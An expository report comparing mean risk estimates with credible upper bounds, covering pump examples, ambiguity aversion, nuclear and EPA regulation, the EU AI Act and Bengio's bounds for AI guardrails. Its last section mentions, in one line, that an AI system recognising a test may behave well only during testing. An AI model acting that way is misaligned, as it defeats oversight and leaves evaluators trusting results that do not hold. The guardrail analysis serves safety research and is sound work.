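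Harm in one place can also change decisions elsewhere. In Howard's numerical example, the failure of one nuclear plant considerably raises the probability of failure at a second, whose operators then have to decide whether to keep running it.

Withdrawing a product doesn't help when many uses happen at once. Suppose 10,000 patients use the same model of pump on the same night, in a region with 20 spare intensive-care beds. Pump A will cause about one overdose and has almost no chance of causing more than 20. Pump B has a 1% chance of causing about 100 overdoses and otherwise causes none. If overdosed patients die without an intensive-care bed, the region should prefer A, even though the expected number of overdoses is the same for both pumps.

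The size of the effect depends on how quickly the losses grow. If the total loss is proportional to the square of the number of overdoses K, then the region needs

E[K²] = n × E[θ] + n(n − 1) × E[θ²]

With n = 10,000, this is about 2 for pump A and 101 for pump B. Kaplan and Garrick raise a similar objection to defining risk as probability times consequence, because that definition equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor accident.

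Losses can also level off. If the first overdose would end the programme and later ones would add no further loss, the region should prefer B, which has a 1% chance of any overdose that night, compared with 63% for A. This is an example of Strigini and Wright's result that a wider spread around the same mean raises the chance of no harm.

A hospital can work out all of these choices using ordinary expected utility and the full posterior, without choosing a credible level.

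### Ellsberg's urns

These calculations treat pump B's 1% as if it were as well established as a 1% chance in a lottery. It may be only an engineer's guess, and many people think we should be more cautious when relying on a guess.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gave the classic examples. In one, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds exactly 50 of each. People who stand to win $100 for naming the right colour usually don't care which colour they bet on, but most would rather draw from the 50:50 urn. No probabilities can explain this, because preferring the 50:50 urn for red suggests that red is more likely there, preferring it for black suggests the same of black, and the two probabilities have to add up to one in each urn. Many people still prefer an urn with a known ratio when its odds are slightly worse, at 49 to 51.

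His other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Adding yellow as a winning colour to both bets reverses their preference. This violates an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the sure-thing principle, under which a result common to two options should not affect the choice between them.

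Ellsberg found that some sophisticated people kept these preferences after thinking them through, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. Others, such as the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, followed the axioms. But the examples concern winning money, and in some later experiments about losses, people preferred the unknown odds. Harm is a loss, so the popularity of Ellsberg's choices only weakly supports extra caution about pump B.

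He proposed a rule that fits the common choices. A person scores each action by

ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable expected utility)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is their confidence in the estimate. If winning has a utility of 6 and ρ is 1/4, red scores 2 and black 0.5, while "red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4. Drawing some sample balls raises ρ, and the scores move towards the ordinary expected utilities.

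With ρ at 3/4 and 0.01 as the worst reasonable rate, the rule treats pump B as equivalent to a pump with a known rate of about 0.0026, which is 26 times pump A's rate. But if the assessor takes the 95% bound as the worst reasonable rate, B's equivalent rate is 0.000075, and the rule ranks B as safer than A. The ranking therefore depends on whether a hypothesis with a probability of 1% counts as reasonable, which is the same problem as choosing a credible level.

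Ellsberg imagines a critic complaining that the rule counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. His cautious decision-maker replies that the rule leads them to choose actions whose expected results don't depend much on which estimate is right, while giving up little if the best estimate is correct. That explains the rule's appeal, but it doesn't show that the protection justifies what they give up. Ellsberg also warns that the rule favours familiar practices, even very risky ones, over new ones, and that people may be deceiving themselves when they feel confident about the familiar odds. For example, a hospital that follows the rule could keep dosing drugs by hand because it thinks it knows how often nurses make mistakes.

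### Two formal models of caution

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) replace the single prior with a set of priors. The decision-maker calculates each action's expected utility under every prior in the set and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if they followed this rule. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two actions likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either.

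Suppose the hospital's engineers can say only that the chance of a fault in pump B is between 0 and 5%. Under the worst prior, 5%, B's predictive probability of harm is 0.0005, five times pump A's, so the hospital chooses A. After 1,000 harmless tests, that probability falls to about two in 100 million, and the hospital switches to B. This worst case is the highest predictive probability over a set of priors, as in conservative Bayesian inference. A 95% bound is instead a percentile of the rate under one prior, so the maxmin model doesn't justify using it.

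The theorem also doesn't show that anyone has such a set of priors in mind. As Nehring (2016) points out, a representation theorem redescribes a class of behaviour in a convenient mathematical form but doesn't explain it.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a probability for each hypothesis and add a separate measure of how much the decision-maker dislikes not knowing which is true. For an action f, they calculate

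V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

The inner average is the expected utility of f if hypothesis π is true. The function φ transforms that value, and the outer average weights the results by μ, the probabilities of the hypotheses. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ bends so that bad values count for more, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx) as the case of constant aversion, with a larger α for a more averse person. Give a harmful use a utility of −1 and a harmless one 0. An uncertain harm rate is then exactly as bad as a known rate of

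(1/α) × ln(E[e^(αθ)])

For pump B before testing, with α = 500, this is ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e⁵) / 500, or about 0.0018. The table gives the equivalent known rate of harm per million uses. Pump A's rate is 100 in every row.

| Aversion α | Pump B, untested | Pump B after 1,000 harmless tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 170 | 0.0075 |
| 500 | 1,800 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 5,400 | 9.6 |
| No limit | 10,000 | 10,000 |

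Any aversion to ambiguity makes the untested pump B worse than A, but even at α = 1,000 the hospital should prefer B after the tests. The decision-maker in the last row considers only the worst rate that is still possible. No number of harmless tests can make the fault impossible, so they never change this decision-maker's assessment of B.

The model separates people's beliefs from their attitude to ambiguity, but it treats the value of α as a matter of taste. People betting their own money can choose α that way, but a regulator who turns down pump B on behalf of patients would have to explain why α should be 500 rather than zero. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a newer foundation and study the case where the decision-maker believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. A long-run harm rate fits that case well, and a regulator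 in that case can ask for tests instead of settling on a value of α.

### Changed plans and refused information

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because people make them once, with nothing to learn along the way. Their examples use an urn like Ellsberg's with the colours changed, so that a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio.

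Suppose someone who follows the maxmin rule plans to bet on "red or yellow" because its chance of winning is known to be two thirds. Before they settle on red, they learn that the ball is not yellow. The chance of black is now somewhere between one third and one, and the chance of red is between zero and two thirds. Black has the better worst case, so they switch to it. Their choices together amount to a bet on "black or yellow", which they had ranked lower at the start.

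Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that each way of handling this conflict has a cost:

- A person who doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "red or yellow", and then end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee. They could have had "black or yellow" for nothing, so they are worse off whatever the ball's colour.
- A person who does foresee it will prefer not to be told whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.
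- A person who forces themselves to keep to the original plan will sometimes let sunk costs decide. In one example, people can pay 3 in advance to win 10 if the ball is yellow. When it turns out not to be yellow, those who paid bet on red and those who didn't pay bet on black, although both groups face the same remaining choice.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that ending up worse off in every case is irrational, but defends the other two patterns. He explains that people would like to be free to have any attitude to ambiguity, to judge each choice only by what can still happen, and to stick to their plans, but they can have any two of these in full, not all three. Someone who refuses free information still values it, but values being held to their plan more. If they could commit to red, they would have no reason to refuse the information.

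Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't think this need for commitment is reasonable. Smokers have good reason to throw away their cigarettes, because they can't argue themselves out of a craving. But people choose how they model an uncertain situation, and they can change a model that makes them avoid evidence.

Their criticism is a serious objection to a safety rule, since a rule that could lead an assessor to avoid looking at free test results would be hard to defend in public. But regulators can commit themselves more easily than gamblers can. If a regulator publishes its acceptance criteria before a trial and keeps to them, it has no reason to avoid the results. The conflict also doesn't arise in every problem. For example, a hospital that follows the maxmin rule and plans to use pump B only if it passes 1,000 tests will still want to use it once it has passed.

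The criticism leaves open where pump B's 1% should come from. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. A decision maker can use expected utility to choose an action given the 1%, but not to establish that 1% is a sensible figure.

### Choosing by the upper bound

If a hospital buys the pump with the lowest upper bound at some fixed level, it will choose B at any level up to 99% and A at any higher level. Nothing about the pumps, the patients or the costs indicates whether the level should be above 99%.

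The rule also ignores how high the harm rate could be above the bound. If pump B's possible fault caused an overdose on every use instead of one in 100, its predictive probability would rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, but its 95% bound would still be zero. A manufacturer who knows that buyers look at the 95% bound can exploit this by selling a design that has a 4% chance of harming one patient in ten and otherwise carries no risk. Its bound is also zero, although its average risk is forty times that of pump A.

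Rankings by 95% bound can reverse when the hospital combines several systems. Suppose a treatment uses ten pumps at once, all from different makers, with unrelated designs and independent chances of a fault. For each one, the hospital can choose a pump like A or a pump like B. If it compares the 95% bounds one pump at a time, it will choose B-type pumps throughout. But the chance that at least one of ten B-type pumps has a fault is 9.6%, so the 95% bound for the whole treatment is 0.01 with B-type pumps and only 0.001 with A-type pumps. The treatment's predictive probability of harm is 0.001 either way.

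A hospital that relied on the 95% bound would also see no benefit in testing Pump B, even though the tests are worth $49.50 per planned use, because the bound is zero both before and after the 1,000 tests.

Raising the level of the credible bound accounts for more of the tail, but it can make the bound too pessimistic. Strigini and Wright argue that assuming a worst-case failure rate doesn't work for complex systems, because there is always some chance that a design fault makes the true rate very high. The control system at Altona railway station and the early Space Shuttle, for example, both failed on first operational use. An assessor who treated the worst possible rate as the true one would reject systems that are probably very reliable.

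An assessor could instead average the rate over the worst 5% of the posterior. This gives 0.0001 for pump A and 0.002 for pump B, and the figure for B would rise if its fault were more dangerous. But the choice of 5% is still arbitrary, and averaging over the worst 1% would raise the figure for B to 0.01.

### Bounds as a demand for evidence

An upper bound is more useful as a requirement that a system must meet before anyone compares its benefits and drawbacks. This requirement can force a developer to collect evidence when a low predictive probability is based only on a favourable guess.

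If a regulator requires the 99.5% bound on Pump B's harm rate to be below one in 10,000, the untested pump fails. After 70 harmless tests, the probability of a fault drops below 0.5%, so the bound drops to zero and the pump passes. The requirement has done some good, because the predictive probability of harm has halved by then. But a pump that saves $50 per use is still worth only about 26 cents per use after subtracting the expected cost of overdoses. Testing should continue, even though the bound can't fall any further.

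*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a better standard for deciding when there is enough evidence. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is better. When the chance of a fault in pump B could be anything from 0 to 5%, neither pump is objectively better. After 1,000 harmless tests, B is better under every prior in that range. Engineers who started with different priors can then agree on the choice.

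Bounds can also protect a regulator from a biased assessor, but only if the assessor doesn't control the prior. A manufacturer who is free to say that pump B has a 1% chance of a fault gets a 95% bound of zero without running any tests. The regulator has to fix the method, including the prior, in advance so that only the test results can change the bound.

Suppose it does so, using a uniform prior and a limit of one harm in 10,000 uses. As calculated earlier, a product needs 9,999 harmless tests for its predictive probability of harm to meet the limit, or 29,955 for its 95% upper bound to meet it. A product whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of passing the shorter trial and a 5% chance of passing the longer one, and worse products have lower chances. These figures don't depend on what the manufacturer believes or says, provided the tests are independent and resemble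 real use.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's urns supports this use of bounds. In everyday life, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may have chosen what is in it, so avoiding bets on unknown odds is sensible. They think people mistakenly carry this habit into experiments where nobody is manipulating the odds. A manufacturer who chooses which evidence to submit is much more like the stranger. For the same reason, the regulator has to count every trial, including failed ones. A manufacturer who can secretly repeat the longer trial 20 times has a 64% chance of passing at least once with a product exactly at the limit.

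## Which number regulators ask for

American nuclear regulators compare a plant's mean risk with their limits, but for earthquakes they hold individual components to a 95% bound. The US Environmental Protection Agency built its cancer estimates on upper bounds. The EU's AI Act defines risk without specifying whether to use a mean or an upper bound.

### Mean frequencies at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) is guidance for owners who want to change a licensed reactor. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the average number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel. The owner calculates how much the change would raise this frequency, and the Commission's staff base their response on the size of the increase. The figures are per million reactor-years.

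| Increase in core damage frequency | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Staff consider the change, normally without a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Staff consider it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| Above 10 | Staff do not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits covers large early releases of radioactive material. Each limit is ten times lower, and a change has to satisfy both sets.

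Regulators ask for means to compare with these limits. The limits derive from the Commission's safety goals, which it intended for comparison with means, so using another statistic would change how strict the limits are. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) adds that a mean is simple to use, fits classical decision theory and reflects every uncertainty the analysts put into the model. In typical plant studies, the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the staff discussed using two criteria, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, and settled on the mean alone.

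The Commission instead sets cautious limits. Its safety goals set the acceptable risk from a plant at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces, and it permits only small increases in risk, partly because the estimates are uncertain.

When a plant has two pumps of the same type and analysts estimate the failure probability of both from the same records, multiplying the two means understates the mean probability that both fail. The same is true of any two backup channels that share an uncertain failure rate. If each pump has a mean failure probability of 0.001, with lognormal uncertainty and an error factor of 10, analysts should expect about seven joint failures in a million demands instead of one. Drouin and colleagues therefore tell analysts to draw one failure probability in each run of a simulation and use it for all such pumps.

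How much more evidence an owner must provide depends on how close the mean is to the limit. If the mean is at least ten times lower than the limit, a qualitative argument about the uncertainties is generally enough. If it is just below or just above the limit, the staff expect a quantitative analysis and compensating safety measures, and they will probably audit the owner's risk model. If it is clearly above the limit, they typically refuse the change unless it reduces the plant's overall risk. A high 95th percentile alone does not move a case into a stricter group, but the staff may examine the whole distribution more closely when the mean is near the limit.

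The mean reflects only the uncertainties included in the model. For other uncertainties, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks owners to rerun the analysis under reasonable alternative assumptions and confirm that the results generally still meet the limits. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as the original's. This standard keeps the work manageable, but it can exclude a minority theory that predicts a much higher accident rate and may account for most of the true mean. No established method exists for analyzing some causes of accidents, such as the way a company is run.

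Ellingwood's figures for Millstone 3 show that the choice of statistic can decide whether a plant meets a limit of 100 accidents per million years. The second team's earthquake curves gave a mean of 86, just under the limit, and a 95% bound of 290, nearly three times the limit. These figures exclude accidents with other causes. With the first team's curves, both the mean and the bound are well below the limit. The choice of curves therefore mattered more than the choice between the mean and the bound.

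### A 95% criterion for earthquakes

According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Detailed and Surrogate Models* (Sezen, Aldemir and colleagues, 2017), an owner must show 95% confidence that a safety-related component has less than a 5% probability of failing in shaking stronger than the design level. The 5% reflects chance, since similar earthquakes can do different amounts of damage, and the 95% is the engineers' confidence in their estimate of that chance. In this report's terms, θ is the probability of failure in an earthquake of a given strength, and its 95% upper bound must be below 0.05.

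Engineers usually describe the shaking that a component can survive with a lognormal distribution. Let A be the median estimate of that strength and a the shaking it has to withstand. Let r be the spread due to chance and s the spread due to ignorance, both on a logarithmic scale. Then, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

95% bound on θ = Φ( [1.645s − ln(A/a)] / r )

mean of θ = Φ( −ln(A/a) / √(r² + s²) )

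If r and s are both 0.3, the 95% bound on the failure probability falls to 5% when the component's median strength is 2.7 times the required level. The mean failure probability is then only 1%. Limiting the mean to 5% instead would require a median strength of only 2.0 times the required level. A component with a ratio of 2.5 would therefore exceed a 5% limit on the bound, which is 7.9%, but meet the same limit on the mean, which is 1.5%.

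Components that barely meet the 95% criterion don't all have the same average risk. In this model the average is 1% if r and s are equal, and rises towards 5% as either shrinks to zero. If engineers treat some of the chance as ignorance, or the reverse, they can change the strength a component needs without changing its predicted risk.

Passing the criterion is also weak evidence that backup equipment would survive when the main equipment fails. Sezen and colleagues modelled two nearly identical electrical cabinets on different floors of a building. They found that the loads on the cabinets were almost perfectly correlated, and that the probability of both failing was about the same as the probability of one failing. An analyst who multiplied two 5% failure probabilities would get 0.25%, when the right answer could be close to 5%.

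Sezen and colleagues also object that current seismic methods combine pessimistic approximations with expert judgement, so nobody can verify how pessimistic the result is. They say older accident models used physically unrealistic but pessimistic assumptions, which distracted plant owners from more important risks and sometimes encouraged changes that might have reduced safety. They recommend realistic models with explicit uncertainty. The main obstacle is computing time. Detailed structural models are too slow to run tens of thousands of times, and the faster substitutes must be accurate enough to trust.

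### Upper bounds on cancer risk

To estimate how many cancers a chemical will cause, a regulator has to estimate emissions, then people's exposure, then the chemical's potency, which is the cancer risk per unit of exposure. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how the Environmental Protection Agency made cautious choices at each of these steps. The agency's new guidelines called for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk, and officials deciding on a rule usually saw only that figure.

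Potency was the hardest part because most of the data came from animals given very large doses. The agency fitted a curve in which the extra risk at a small dose d is roughly

q₁d + q₂d² + …

It then replaced the best-fitting value of q₁ with the largest value consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. This is a classical confidence limit, not a percentile of a posterior, but it served the same purpose as a credible bound. The substitution usually doubled or tripled the estimated risk, and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude.

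The large jumps come from the shape of the dose-response curve. Suppose a high dose causes cancer in 10% of animals. At a dose a thousand times smaller, the risk is about one in 10,000 if it is proportional to the dose, but about one in ten million if it is proportional to the square of the dose. Animal tests at high doses may not distinguish the two curves, and an upper bound on q₁ allows for the possibility that risk is proportional to dose.

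Other choices also raised the estimate. The agency converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of weight, which raised estimates from mice about 13-fold and from rats about sixfold. It counted benign tumours along with malignant ones and used the most sensitive species tested.

Nichols and Zeckhauser complained mainly that regulators exaggerated some hazards more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the agency overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the agency restricts B and manufacturers switch to A, more people get cancer. When the agency bases its estimate on the most sensitive species, testing additional species can make a chemical look more dangerous but never safer.

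Their most detailed case is the agency's 1985 decision to cut the lead in petrol. Critics warned that the cut might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than a thousand times the usual concentration, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only effects seen at or near existing exposures, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison was therefore biased towards leaving the lead in. The agency still went ahead, because the estimated lead risks were much larger despite this bias and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall.

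In this case, the method could have led to a bad decision but didn't. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that it is an open question whether cautious assessments raise or lower total risk. They also cite John Morrall's review, which found that cancer rules generally cost much more per life saved than safety rules. That is better evidence of misdirected effort, although part of the difference could reflect a deliberate choice to spend more on preventing cancer.

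The agency's defence was that government should err on the side of safety when it doesn't know the risk. It also pointed out that benign tumours can become malignant and that some people are more sensitive than others. The best-fitting value of q₁ can change greatly with a slight change in the data, and can even be negative, which would mean that small doses prevent cancer. In Discover Magazine's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, another US regulator, disputed the wider charge that risk experts are overcautious.

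Nichols and Zeckhauser propose that scientists give a probability for each plausible risk estimate and that officials use the mean. In their example, there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the upper estimate and nearly twice the most likely one. If the limit were 5 in 100,000, the chemical would pass if officials used the mean but fail if they used the upper estimate. Using a mean would also address the instability in the values of q₁, provided the prior ruled out negative values.

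The proposal requires scientists to supply the probabilities, which is difficult when, as Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves say, nobody can determine which assumptions are best. It might also lower the estimates by less than their criticism suggests. They mention an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which the eight combinations of two possible values for each of three factors gave risks that differed by up to a factor of 35,000. If all eight were equally likely, the mean would be at least an eighth of the highest estimate, so the agency's figure would be at most eight times the mean.

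### Multiplying several bounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors, using twice the expected value for each gives 32 times the expected risk. Percentiles compound in a similar way. In the table, each factor has independent lognormal uncertainty and a 95% bound three times its median, and the results are multiples of the product of the medians.

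| Factors | Mean | True 95% bound | Product of the 95% bounds | Actual level of that product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 9 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 27 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 11.7 | 243 | 99.99% |

The true bound grows more slowly because the five factors are unlikely to be high together. On a logarithmic scale, the total spread grows with the square root of the number of factors, but an assessor who multiplies the bounds treats it as growing with the number itself. To get a 95% bound on the product of five factors, the assessor would have to multiply five 77% bounds.

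An assessor who calls 243 a 95% bound therefore overstates the true bound about 21-fold and the mean about 80-fold. With three factors, the assessor would overstate the bound only fourfold. A regulator will thus tend to treat a chemical assessed in five uncertain steps as worse than one assessed in three, even if the risks are the same.

Multiplying bounds can also understate the risk. Suppose each of the five factors independently has a 4% chance of being 100 times its usual value. Each 95% bound is then the usual value, and the product of the bounds is the product of the usual values. But there is an 18% chance that at least one factor is high, so the true 95% bound on the product is 100 times greater. Without assumptions about the factors' distributions or how they are related, five 95% bounds guarantee only a 75% bound on the product, because each may fail 5% of the time and the failures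 may never coincide.

If all five factors rise and fall together, for example because they depend on the same flawed study, the product of their 95% bounds is a correct 95% bound. The assessor has to know how the errors are related before assigning a level to that product. The means of independent factors can be multiplied to get the mean of their product, but when the factors are related, as with the two pumps, the assessor has to account for the relationship here too.

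### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that this definition leaves two questions about probability open. The definition doesn't specify the event, which could be harm in one interaction or harm at any time in a year. It also doesn't specify how to treat epistemic uncertainty. An assessor could use an upper quantile for the probability to be cautious, a lower one to avoid unnecessary regulation, or the observed frequency of harm, which is zero if no harm has been observed.

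These choices matter because companies do much of the assessment themselves. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as helping judges interpret the law, but a provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk. Providers of high-risk systems must keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading of probability suits it.

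Suppose a provider runs some tests and finds no harm. With a uniform prior and independent tests, the results could support any of these figures:

| Reading of "probability" | After 100 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of harms | 0 | 0 |
| 5th percentile of the harm rate | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Predictive probability, next interaction | 1% | 0.01% |
| 95% bound on the harm rate | 2.9% | 0.03% |
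| Predictive probability of any harm in 1,000 interactions | 91% | 9% |

The choice of event makes a larger difference here than the choice between a mean and a bound. Requiring the figure in the first row would also reward a provider for testing as little as possible, since more tests can only raise that figure above zero. Gasiola and colleagues give the same warning about companies that limit the data they collect. The figures in every other row fall as harmless tests accumulate, so requiring any of them would give a provider with a safe product a reason to test it more.

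Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would reveal when a company had picked a convenient one, but a company could report all five figures and still nobody would know which one has to be below the limit. They also argue that the Act puts severity before probability. It bans police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, whatever the chance of harm in a particular case. For such uses, neither the mean nor the bound affects the classification.

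Official guidance has not settled which number regulators want. The general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain no method for estimating a probability. They focus on a system's intended purpose. Under these principles, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding certain uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. The draft, published on 19 May 2026, is not binding and covers only classification. Separate guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt a final version of the draft by the end of 2026. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now take effect on 2 December 2027, so there is still time to specify which probability providers should report.

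### One plant under both rules

Siu and colleagues illustrate the mean with a reactor whose core damage frequency has a lognormal distribution, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 and 100 per million reactor-years. Suppose another reactor's core damage frequency is twice as high at every percentile, and the regulator's limit is 100 per million reactor-years.

| Rule | Frequency per million reactor-years | Result |
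|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53 | Pass |
| 85% bound | 85 | Pass |
| 90% bound | 120 | Fail |
| 95% bound | 200 | Fail |

The reactor's true frequency has about a 12% chance of being above the limit, but the mean rule lets the owner run it as it is. To meet the 95% rule, the owner could fit equipment that halves the frequency, and with it the average risk. The owner could also pass by paying for studies that reduce the error factor from 10 to about 2 but leave the mean at 53. The average risk would then stay the same, and the public would gain only the assurance that a much higher frequency is unlikely.

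The regulator could also approve this reactor by keeping the 95% rule and raising the limit to 200 or more. For moderately wide lognormal distributions, the 95% bound is between three and four times the mean, so a bound rule with a limit of about 350 would give much the same decisions as a mean rule with a limit of 100. Raising the limit does not make the two rules agree on a reactor with a 96% chance of a frequency of 10 and a 4% chance of a hidden flaw that raises it to 5,000. Its 95% bound is 10, so the bound rule would approve it under either limit, but its mean is 210, more than twice the mean rule's limit.

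## Blocking an AI system's actions with either number

A guardrail has to accept or reject each action an AI system proposes before the system carries it out, whereas a nuclear regulator can spend months on one application. The guardrail can compare either the predictive probability of harm or a credible upper bound with its threshold. Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed a third figure, the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. A theorem connects this figure to the true risk, but its conditions are hard to meet outside small simulations. In a simulation by Bengio and his colleagues, the figure did no better overall than the predictive probability.

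In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for judging every action separately because safety tests are only spot checks. Conditions in use may differ from test conditions, and an AI system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

### One action and three theories

Suppose a guardrail has three theories about what a proposed action would do, and blocks any action whose estimated risk is above 0.005.

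| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The predictive probability is the sum of the last column, about 0.015, and nearly all of it comes from theory 3. A guardrail that uses this probability rejects the action. The first two theories hold 97% of the posterior, so the 95% bound is 0.001, and a guardrail that uses the bound accepts the action. At a 98% level, the bound would be 0.5 and the guardrail would reject the action.

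If the threshold reflects the stakes, meaning that harm is 200 times as bad as the action is useful, the expected harm from acting is three times the benefit. Rejecting the action is then right, provided the three posterior probabilities are sound.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever theory that is. They illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' harm probabilities, the majority can pull the result below the right member's figure. Using the highest probability that any member gives prevents this.

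Real theories differ in plausibility, and for almost any action someone can invent a theory under which it ends in disaster. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for deciding which theories to consider.

### A bound for independent data

The first rule in the paper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its harm probability, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. In the example, theory 3 has the largest product, so the bound is 0.5 and the guardrail rejects the action.

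Proposition 3.3 covers the case where the observations are independent draws from the true theory. It shows that after enough observations the bound is never below the true harm probability. The proof has two steps. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true theory, so from some point onwards the true theory has a higher posterior than any rival. Now write w* and h* for the true theory's posterior and harm probability, and w′ and h′ for those of the theory with the largest product. Then

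w* × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w* × h*

The first inequality holds because w* is the highest posterior, and the second because w′ × h′ is the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h′ ≥ h*.

The proposition does not specify how many observations are enough. Suppose an action causes harm once in 1,000 trials. The guardrail initially assigns 1% probability to the correct theory and 99% to a rival that puts the rate at one in 10,000. The rival has the larger product of probability and harm rate, so the bound is ten times too low. Correcting this takes about 1,600 trials on average, during which one or two harms are expected.

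An AI agent's data are also rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later.

### A bound for dependent data

Without independence, the posterior may never converge on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues instead examine how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall by chance.

The answer comes from its reciprocal, W = 1/w*. Let pᵢ(z) be the probability that theory i gives to the next observation z, and let p*(z) be the true theory's. By Bayes' theorem, observing z changes W to

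W × Σ wᵢ pᵢ(z) / p*(z)

The expected new value is the sum, over every z that could occur, of p*(z) times the new value for that z. The p*(z) cancels, leaving W times a sum of probabilities that is at most 1, so on average W never rises.

The paper compares W to a share price that gives investors no expected profit. If the price had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, investors could expect to make money by buying at the start and selling if it got there. Since they can't, the chance must be at most one in 20. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 0.1, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.005.

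Two bounds on the true harm probability follow. The weaker one, Proposition 4.3, divides the largest product by that floor:

h* ≤ (largest product) / (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

In the three-theory example, with a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.015 / 0.005 = 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The stronger one, Proposition 4.5, uses a set of plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability, highest first, and includes a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. This ratio is 0.07/0.97, or about 0.072, for theory 2 and 0.03 for theory 3. With α = 0.05, the set contains the first two theories, the highest harm probability among them is 0.001, and the guardrail accepts. With α = 0.01, the set contains all three theories, the highest harm probability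 is 0.5, and the guardrail rejects.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. The maximum is then at least the true harm probability at every step and for every possible action.

The guarantee depends on the true theory's prior weight as well as on α, so α is not itself an error rate. If that weight is 0.1, α = 0.05 gives a guarantee of less than 50%, and a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.005. Because no prior weight exceeds 1, α = 0.05 can never give a 95% guarantee.

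### How the maximum differs from a percentile

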